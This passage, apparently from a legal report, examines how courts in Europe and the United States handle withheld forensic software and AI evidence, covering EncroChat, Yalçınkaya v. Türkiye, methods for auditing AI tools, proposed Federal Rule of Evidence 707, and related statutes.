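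The ministry proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. It classed breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, which is hard to justify because a breath-test machine calculates its result, and reviewers in New Jersey found an error in the code for that calculation. The presumption remains the law. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but in September 2026 its website still listed the consultation only as closed.

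### EncroChat

EncroChat sold modified phones that encrypted users' messages. Its servers were in France, and many of its customers were criminals. In 2020 French police, with Dutch help and a French judge's authorisation, installed spying software on the phones through a fake update. The operation reached about 32,000 users in 122 countries, as Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) recount in a critique of the later European ruling. Europol, the EU's police agency, distributed the messages, and by mid-2023 it had counted about 6,500 arrests.

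France classified the method as a defence secret, so defendants could read the messages that prosecutors attributed to them but could not examine the software that had copied them. Suppose one message offers 20 kilograms of cocaine and the next in the file arranges a meeting. If the software missed a refusal sent in between, the conversation would look like an agreement. A defendant who remembers the refusal can tell the court about it, but an expert cannot check whether the software sometimes lost messages.

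As a partial substitute for disclosure, French law provided for a certificate from the technical service that the results were genuine. The Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy in April 2022, partly because of such safeguards. That October, France's highest criminal court overturned a ruling against an EncroChat defendant because the file lacked the certificate. The certificate makes an official answerable for the data, but the defence still has to trust that official.

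#### The English and German rulings

The secrecy raised an unusual problem in England, where prosecutors generally cannot use messages intercepted in transit but can use messages taken from storage under a suitable warrant. The outcome depended on whether the French software had copied the messages in transit or from storage, and France had not disclosed how the software worked. In February 2021 the Court of Appeal accepted a trial judge's finding, based on expert evidence, that the software had copied them from the phones' memory, so prosecutors could use them. In 2023 a specialist tribunal also found that the National Crime Agency had properly obtained its warrant.

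German courts focused on whether they could use evidence that another country had collected. A Berlin court refused in 2021 because German police had no specific suspicion against most of the users when the hacking took place, but a higher court in Berlin reversed that decision. In March 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that judges could use the messages to prosecute serious crimes, even if the French operation did not meet every condition that German law would have imposed on German police.

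The English judges at least had to decide how the software worked, because the statute made it relevant, while the German judges could decide most of the legal dispute without knowing how it worked.

#### The EU court's ruling

The Berlin court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether German prosecutors had properly obtained the messages through a European Investigation Order, which authorities in one EU country use to request evidence from another. In April 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor could request existing evidence without going to a judge if German law allowed that in a domestic case (Case C-670/22, summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *EncroChat*, 2024). It also held that France should have notified Germany before hacking phones there, so that German authorities could object.

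The court did not make the order depend on whether the defence could verify the data. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* explains that secrecy about the technology did not matter at that stage, as long as the later trial was fair. But the trial court must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a "preponderant influence" on the findings of fact.

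This rule lets a state keep its method secret, but the state may then lose the evidence. CIPA can force the same choice on American prosecutors. The rule could be powerful because the messages were the main evidence in most EncroChat cases. Its weakness is that the court did not define what counts as commenting effectively on evidence. Prosecutors can argue that defendants do so when they deny writing a message or explain what it meant. Defence lawyers can reply that nobody can comment effectively on whether a file is complete without access to the original data or the tool. eucrim predicted that courts would continue to disagree about this.

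Partouche and Berthélémy also object to how the ruling divides the work between courts. The judge who reviews the order need not consider whether the data are intact. The ruling leaves that question to the trial judge, who has only what France agreed to send. eucrim adds that no court had tested the original hacking operation against German law.

#### Later decisions

In October 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, published its decision in *A.L. and E.J. v. France*. Two users in Britain had complained about the hacking. The court rejected the complaints as inadmissible because the men had not first used the remedies available in France, so it did not decide whether the secrecy was acceptable.

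The Berlin court acquitted its defendant in December 2024, holding that it could not use the messages. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected a complaint about EncroChat evidence the month before, and in January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice again allowed such evidence in a cannabis case. The EU ruling gave defendants a better argument but did not stop other German courts from using the messages. The campaign group Fair Trials argues that defendants still cannot question the French authorities about how they acquired and processed the data.

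### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye

The European Court of Human Rights considered withheld data more fully in the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a Turkish schoolteacher. The Turkish government blamed the failed coup of July 2016 on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whose movement it had designated a terrorist organisation. Turkey's intelligence agency had already accessed the server of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, and concluded that only members of the organisation used it. Police arrested Yalçınkaya in September 2016. In 2017 a court convicted him of belonging to the organisation, mainly because he had used the app, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison.

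#### What the defence lacked

Yalçınkaya had the reports that officials had prepared from the ByLock data, but not the raw data. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) shows why access to the raw data mattered. The intelligence agency had obtained the data in early 2016 but did not give them to prosecutors until December. By then, officials had already used them to arrest people. The measures the government described could preserve the data after the handover, but could not show that nobody had changed them before it.

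He also did not have his decrypted messages or a list of the people he had contacted. An appeal court requested both, then upheld his conviction without waiting for them. The messages and the list reached the case file only after the conviction was final.

The messages might have shown whether he had used ByLock for the organisation or for something else. This mattered because anyone could download the app from public sites until early 2016. The intelligence agency itself reported more than 100,000 downloads from Google's app store and between 500,000 and a million from other sites. It found 215,092 users on the server. These figures gave the Turkish courts reason to examine the agency's claim, though they do not show that outsiders used ByLock, since people can download an app several times or never use it.

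#### Why the trial was unfair

The European judges saw too little reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock. Phone-company records showed connections from his phone to the app's server. Such records had sometimes been misleading, because other software could connect a phone to the server without its owner's knowledge, but in his case they agreed with a user ID from the server.

The European judges nevertheless held by 16 votes to 1 that his trial had been unfair. The Turkish courts had not explained why he could not have the raw data. They had not answered his request for an independent examination, his questions about inconsistent lists of users, or his argument that the app was publicly available. The government told the European judges that releasing the data would endanger investigations and other users' privacy, but no Turkish court had given him those reasons, so he could not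 dispute them.

The European court accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the raw data. But if the defence cannot test evidence directly, national judges must subject it to the "most searching scrutiny". The Turkish judges had largely adopted the intelligence agency's conclusions instead.

The court also found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had punished Yalçınkaya without a proper legal basis. The offence required proof that he knew the organisation's criminal aims and intended to support them. Turkish judges had instead created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt" from use of the app, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). He probably did use the app, but the judges inferred too much from that, so even full access to the data would not have fixed the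 problem.

### The European fair-trial test

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. This includes equality of arms, which means each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The prosecution must normally disclose all relevant material, even if it has not examined the material or does not consider it relevant. Defendants may have to give specific reasons for requesting material.

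A state can withhold evidence to protect national security, police methods or another person's rights, but only as far as strictly necessary. The court then asks whether the procedure made up for, or "counterbalanced", the harm to the defence. For example, a judge might review the secret material, appoint an independent expert, or let the defence argue whether secrecy is justified. The court also considers how reliable the evidence is and how much the conviction depended on it. Withholding the workings of a program is more serious if its output is the only evidence than if three witnesses also saw the crime.

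An American admissibility hearing addresses a narrower question.

| | US admissibility hearing | European fair-trial review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the method reliable or generally accepted? | Was the trial fair as a whole? |
| Timing | Usually before trial | In Strasbourg, after national appeals |
| Effect of secrecy | The method can still pass | The state needs a reason and safeguards |
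| Role of other evidence | Little, since the hearing concerns the method | Considerable, since it affects how much the secrecy mattered |
| If the defendant wins | The jury does not hear the evidence | The court finds a violation and may recommend a retrial |

The European approach has an advantage for defendants like Hunter Anderson, whose appeal failed partly because the Third Circuit considered *Daubert* separate from the rules on disclosure. Under Article 6, a judge has to consider reliability and disclosure together. If prosecutors refuse to disclose a program's code, the refusal is a reason to examine the program's output more closely.

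The European Court of Human Rights leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law and has no equivalent of the *Daubert* factors on testing and error rates. A national court could therefore admit a poorly tested method without breaching Article 6, as long as the defence had a real chance to challenge it and the judge answered the defence's arguments. National courts are supposed to apply Article 6 during the trial, but if one doesn't, the defendant may wait years for a ruling from the European court, which in Yalçınkaya's case came six years after his conviction.

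### Where the test has not secured disclosure

Article 6 often gives defendants a better procedure but not the withheld information, as two British cases decided on the same day in February 2000 show. In *Rowe and Davis v. the United Kingdom*, prosecutors had withheld evidence without telling the trial judge, and the European court found the trial unfair. In *Jasper v. the United Kingdom*, the trial judge had read the material and approved withholding it. The court found no violation, by 9 votes to 8, although the defence never learned what the material was.

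The size of a data set can also limit access. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), a case about bank executives, the court held that defendants did not have a right to everything investigators had collected. It repeated this in *Yalçınkaya* and did not order Turkey to release the raw ByLock data, saying it could not determine whether, or in what form, Turkey should have shared them.

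A Strasbourg judgment also does not overturn a conviction. Yalçınkaya got a retrial, but a Turkish court convicted him again in September 2024 and imposed the same sentence. In June 2025, Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe urges Turkey to complete retrial in Yalçınkaya case* reported that the Committee of Ministers, the government representatives who supervise compliance, had pressed Turkey to complete the retrial in line with European standards.

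About 8,500 similar applications were before the court at the time of the 2023 judgment, and Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users. In 2025 the court ruled for another 239 people, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025), and it decided further groups of cases that year. In May 2026 it went further in *Yasak v. Türkiye*, which did not depend on ByLock. Yeşil explains in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (2026) that the court found a violation because Turkish judges had inferred criminal intent from activities such as lawful work and banking. That ruling helps people who dispute what the evidence proves, but it does not give them access to withheld data.

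Turkish government figures from October 2026 cover 2,659 applicants in four of the 2025 judgments. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) reports that Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests to reopen cases, but that only 24 of those cases had ended in final acquittals. The other 1,475 were still in trial or appeal courts, so the low number of acquittals partly reflects delay. In early December the Committee of Ministers again called on Turkey to correct the systemic problems behind the convictions.

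## How can an AI system be checked when its maker will not disclose how it works?

An expert could find the function that dropped data in FST because a programmer had written it as an instruction. The developers of a trained AI system instead write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system gives good answers on a collection of examples (the training data). The weights determine most of what the system does, so an expert can learn much less about its behaviour from its source code.

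Suppose a company trains the same face-recognition program twice, once on photos that are mostly of middle-aged white men and once on a more varied collection. The source code is identical, but the second system will probably make fewer mistakes with young black women. An expert who has only the code can't tell which system the police used. Having the weights wouldn't be enough to tell either, because they are a long list of numbers with no comments to explain them.

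A system's output also depends on its settings and version. The same weights may produce ten candidates or none, depending on the similarity threshold. If the company replaces the weights between the search and the trial, an expert who tests the new version may learn little about the old one. Cen and colleagues add that some AI systems give different answers to the same input, and that nearly identical development procedures can produce different systems. A published description of the method satisfied the court in *Chubbs*, but for a trained model, such a description would be an even worse substitute for testing.

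### What an examiner would need

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents usually lack. The table applies them to a face search.

| Kind of access | What a defence expert would need |
|---|---|
| Model | The version police used, or a way to run it on chosen images |
| Data | Information about the faces used in training and testing, and about the database police searched |
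| Documentation | Records of the threshold, the design choices, earlier tests and known faults |
| Logs | The original and edited images, every search the operator ran, and the full lists of candidates |
| Expertise | Someone who can design the tests and interpret the results |
| Computing power | Enough to run thousands of searches |
| Infrastructure | Software tools for running the tests and recording the results |

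Arguments about access tend to focus on the first four, but an expert may be unable to use them without the others. In *Caneiro*, Nathaniel Adams had STRmix's code but could not build a working copy.

Even a large company can have trouble inspecting an AI system on its maker's computers. In a civil lawsuit, The New York Times and other publishers accused OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models, and OpenAI gave them two virtual machines for searching its training data. The Times said it had spent over 150 hours on the work when the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the system. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself. A public defender who tests software on the maker's computers also risks losing work, and has a much smaller budget for redoing it.

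Logs can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a rejected visa applicant wanted to know how a program called Chinook had presented the application to the immigration officer. The government deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day. It said the program displayed information and did not make decisions, and the court found that the officer's working notes and a related risk indicator were not relevant. A judge can order a company to keep its logs, as one did with OpenAI in 2025, but an order cannot recover logs that have already been destroyed. A defence lawyer therefore has reason to ask for preservation before arguing about disclosure.

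### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues argue that several kinds of access can serve the same purpose, so a company can protect what it considers most sensitive and offer another kind of access instead. Courts, however, often treat access as a choice between handing over the code and withholding it.

Eric Loomis could not check whether a mistake in his arrest record would have changed his COMPAS score. If his lawyer had been able to run the program, they could have changed the number of arrests and seen whether the score fell, without learning the formula. If the formula is simple, an expert might work it out from enough runs, so the company could reasonably ask for a protective order or a limit on the number of runs.

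Some missing information can't be replaced with other evidence. Running the current version of a program can't show what a deleted version did, and a company's summary of its tests can't show how the program handles an image unlike any the company tested.

### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test for deciding how much access to give. They designed it mainly for civil lawsuits and based it on the "cause of action", the legal claim that the person suing has to prove. A criminal defendant has no such claim, so the closest equivalent is the minimum access needed to reproduce the disputed result.

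Suppose police run a dark image from a shop camera through facial recognition software to find a robber. The software ranks the defendant third, and the shopkeeper then picks the defendant from a photo array. The defence asks for access to the software.

The judge first compares what each side has. The defence has a printed list of candidates, the police have the original image and the search records, and the company has the model. Cen and colleagues would let the judge treat everyone who jointly controls the material as one party, so that the police and the company could not each say that the other has it. The request fails if the defence can already prove its point, or if it could not do so even with everything the other side has.

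The judge then weighs the benefit of the requested access against its risk to the company, and compares the result with the same calculation for the minimum access:

benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of minimum / risk of minimum

The benefit is roughly what the defence would have to spend to recreate the access for itself. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the chance of that loss. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

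| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: repeat the search on the same version | $200,000 | $10,000 | 20 |
| The minimum, plus 2,000 test searches and the logs | $600,000 | $20,000 | 30 |
| The weights and all the training photos | $10 million | $2 million | 5 |

The judge would allow the test searches and refuse the weights and photos.

If a request passes, the company can propose an alternative, such as having an independent laboratory run the searches. The alternative must be as useful for what the defence wants to prove and have at least as high a ratio of benefit to risk. The company could also withhold the material and accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to assume the material would have helped the defence. That inference would hurt the prosecution, not the company, so a company that cares more about its secrets than about the conviction would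 have little to lose.

The test has a clear advantage over the rulings on TrueAllele, because confidentiality counts only as part of the risk and can't override everything else. It also gives the judge a reason to look for a compromise. But the formula is a poor fit for criminal cases, because it measures how expensive the information is to recreate rather than how likely it is to reveal a mistake. Suppose the defence also wants the company's fault records, which would cost $50,000 to recreate and add $5,000 of risk to the minimum. The ratio would drop from 20 to about 17, and the request would fail, although $5,000 is a small risk compared with a prison sentence.

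The first step also brings back part of the problem the test is meant to solve, because a judge has to guess what the defence would find to decide whether full access would help. Judges could avoid some of this guesswork by asking instead whether the software contributed to the case and whether the defence can check its result.

### Testing the tool under the conditions of the case

Abebe and colleagues focus on what the defence should do once it can run the software. They call their proposal "robust adversarial testing", after both the adversarial legal system and research on how machine-learning systems fail under difficult conditions. The defence chooses inputs that resemble the evidence in the case and the measure of error that matters most to the defendant. In a validation study, developers usually make both choices.

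An overall error rate can be much lower than the rate for the kind of image used in a defendant's case. Suppose a company tests its face-recognition software on 10,000 images. In 9,800 of them, the face is clear and seen from the front, and the software names the wrong person for 0.5%, or 49. The other 200 are dark images taken from the side, and it names the wrong person for 30%, or 60. The company can truthfully report an error rate of about 1.1%, or 109 mistakes in 10,000 searches. A defendant whom police found through a dark image taken from the side needs to know that the error rate for such images was 30%.

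The choice of measure matters because a program can make more than one kind of mistake. A version that rarely reports a match will produce few false matches but miss many real ones. Police may care about the misses, while an innocent defendant cares about the false matches.

The same reasoning applies to DNA software. Abebe and colleagues cite a list of more than 20 factors that affect its performance, so a laboratory could pass a validation study without testing the combination of factors found in a particular case.

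Prosecutors could object that the defence will choose unfairly difficult tests. This is a real danger, especially if the defence tries many groups of images and reports only the worst result. Suppose a program is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of image. If the defence tests 20 kinds with 40 images each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one kind will show an error rate of 12.5% or more through luck alone. To address the objection, the defence can write down the test conditions beforehand, and a judge can let prosecutors run their own tests.

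A small test can also make software look more accurate than it is. If the software makes no mistakes on 20 dark images, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images with no mistakes. The tester must know who is in each image, so someone may have to photograph volunteers in similar light and at a similar angle.

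### What black-box testing can't reveal

These tests are a form of black-box testing, which means judging a system only from its inputs and outputs. They can measure how often a system is wrong, but they are less useful for finding out why.

A face-recognition program might match two men partly because they wear similar glasses. A tester could edit out the glasses and repeat the search, but would first have to suspect that the glasses mattered. An expert with access to the training data might notice that most photos of people with glasses came from a small group, and would then know to test the effect of glasses.

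The training data can also make test results look better than they should. If the company trained its system on the photos that the expert uses for testing, the system may recognise those faces more easily than new ones. The expert usually can't detect this from the outputs alone.

Testing the software also cannot show how the operator used it. An officer might have edited an image five times, searched with every version and kept only the result that included the defendant. The defence needs the search logs to find that out.

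Finally, the tester has to know that the system being tested is the one the police used. If the software runs on the company's own servers, the company can change it without anyone else noticing. Police could reduce this problem by recording the version and settings for every search, and the company could keep old versions for as long as cases that relied on them could be tried or appealed.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

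Neither proposal binds a court. The main attempt at a binding federal rule for AI evidence was proposed Rule 707. Rule 702 covers expert testimony, which leaves a gap when no expert testifies, and Rule 707 would have filled that gap.

In an article covered by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but it concerns authenticity and sets a much lower standard. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the rules committee did not intend judges to use that weaker test for AI.

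The draft published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a human witness. The party offering the evidence would have had to show that it would help the jury, that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the case. The text Law360 quoted exempted the output of basic scientific instruments.

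The committee was unsure about its proposal from the start. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

#### The arguments in the comments

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and that a party should not be able to avoid the usual safeguards by leaving out the expert.

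According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. That is true when an expert testifies, but not when the witness is a non-expert, like the police officer Bellin describes.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free markets and limited government, feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, because lawyers might read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to offer it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her answer is convincing on the law, since the draft would have added a requirement and removed none, but how lawyers would have behaved is less certain.

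Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation wrote that the term, taken literally, would include a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its January hearing argued that the rule should set its own standards for machines rather than make judges adapt a rule written for human experts. The drawback is that the same software would then face a different test depending on whether an expert presented it.

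#### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a new version that replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and required notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft explanatory note, included in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, is more relevant to secrecy than the rule itself. It would have told judges to consider:

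- whether the training data represented the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances;
- which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, for instance through a research licence;
- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why it works.

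Prosecutors would have had a harder time satisfying a judge if the company refused all access. The note also said that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and citing studies that show a low error rate. Prosecutors could therefore rely on a low average error rate unless the judge insisted on tests under conditions like those in the case.

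The rule would not have required companies to disclose anything, and it would have done little for most of the defendants in the earlier disputes. Hunter Anderson's case already involved an expert, so Rule 702 applied. In *Arteaga* and *Miles*, the prosecutors were not offering the face search as evidence at trial.

#### What happened to it

The committee decided not to seek another round of public comment, which the new version needed before it could advance. It reported this decision to the judiciary's main rules committee for the meeting of 3–4 June 2026. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, wrote that members also wanted time to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges.

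They planned to hear from lawyers and technical experts on 15 October 2026. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, one purpose of the event was to decide whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, judges must handle AI evidence under the existing rules.

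Bellin proposes using hearsay law to fill the gap. The committee had thought hearsay unlikely to apply to a machine, so his approach would require judges to take a broader view of hearsay. He adds that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

### Laws and bills on particular tools

Legislatures have written narrower rules for some of these tools. Some of these rules give defendants information, while others require testing or make police and companies keep records.

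| Law or bill | Status | What it requires | Who can use or enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, US Congress | Not enacted | Disclosure and testing | Defendants in federal cases, if it passed |
| Idaho law on pretrial risk scores, 2019 | In force | Disclosure | Defendants, in their own cases |
| Maryland law on face recognition, 2024 | In force | Disclosure | Defendants, and judges who can exclude evidence |
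| Washington State law on face recognition, 2020 | In force | Disclosure and access for testing | Defendants, and public agencies that buy the software |
| Virginia law on face recognition, 2022 | In force | Testing | State officials who approve the software |
| California SB 524, 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Labelling and record-keeping | Mainly defence lawyers who request the records |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Taking effect in stages | Testing, documentation and record-keeping | Mainly national regulators |

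The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, first introduced by Representative Mark Takano in 2019, would go furthest for defendants. It would stop companies from using trade secrets to withhold relevant evidence from defendants in federal criminal cases, and would have NIST set standards and run a testing programme for forensic software. Defendants who can't afford an expert could still benefit from the government's test results.

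Idaho has a similar rule for a much smaller group of tools. Its law opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial risk assessment to public inspection, and lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. The makers of these tools can't use trade secrets to block discovery. A defendant in Loomis's position could have used such a law to find out how much each answer counted, but Idaho's law covers only scores used before trial, and his case concerned sentencing.

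Laws on face recognition mostly leave the model secret. Washington requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used the technology, and suppliers to give outsiders a way to test its accuracy across different groups of people. Virginia instead requires the software to score at least 98% for true matches in a NIST evaluation. That should keep out the worst products, but software that scores well on NIST's images may do worse on a dark still from a shop camera.

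California's SB 524 deals with the missing drafts that worried prosecutors in King County. If an officer uses AI to write an official report, the report must say so and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it used. A defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final report and the video. The law doesn't require anyone to test the program or explain how it works.

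The EU AI Act classes many law-enforcement systems as high-risk, including those that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend. Their makers must test them, document how they work and check the quality of their training data. The systems must also record events automatically, and the police must keep those logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a case that takes years to reach trial, unless another law or a court order requires police to keep them longer. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027.

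Under the EU's AI Act, national regulators can demand the documentation for a high-risk system. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to check whether the system complies and if testing and the documentation have proved insufficient. The Act gives people a limited right to an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system, but it does not give defendants access to the code, so they still have to ask the criminal court for it.
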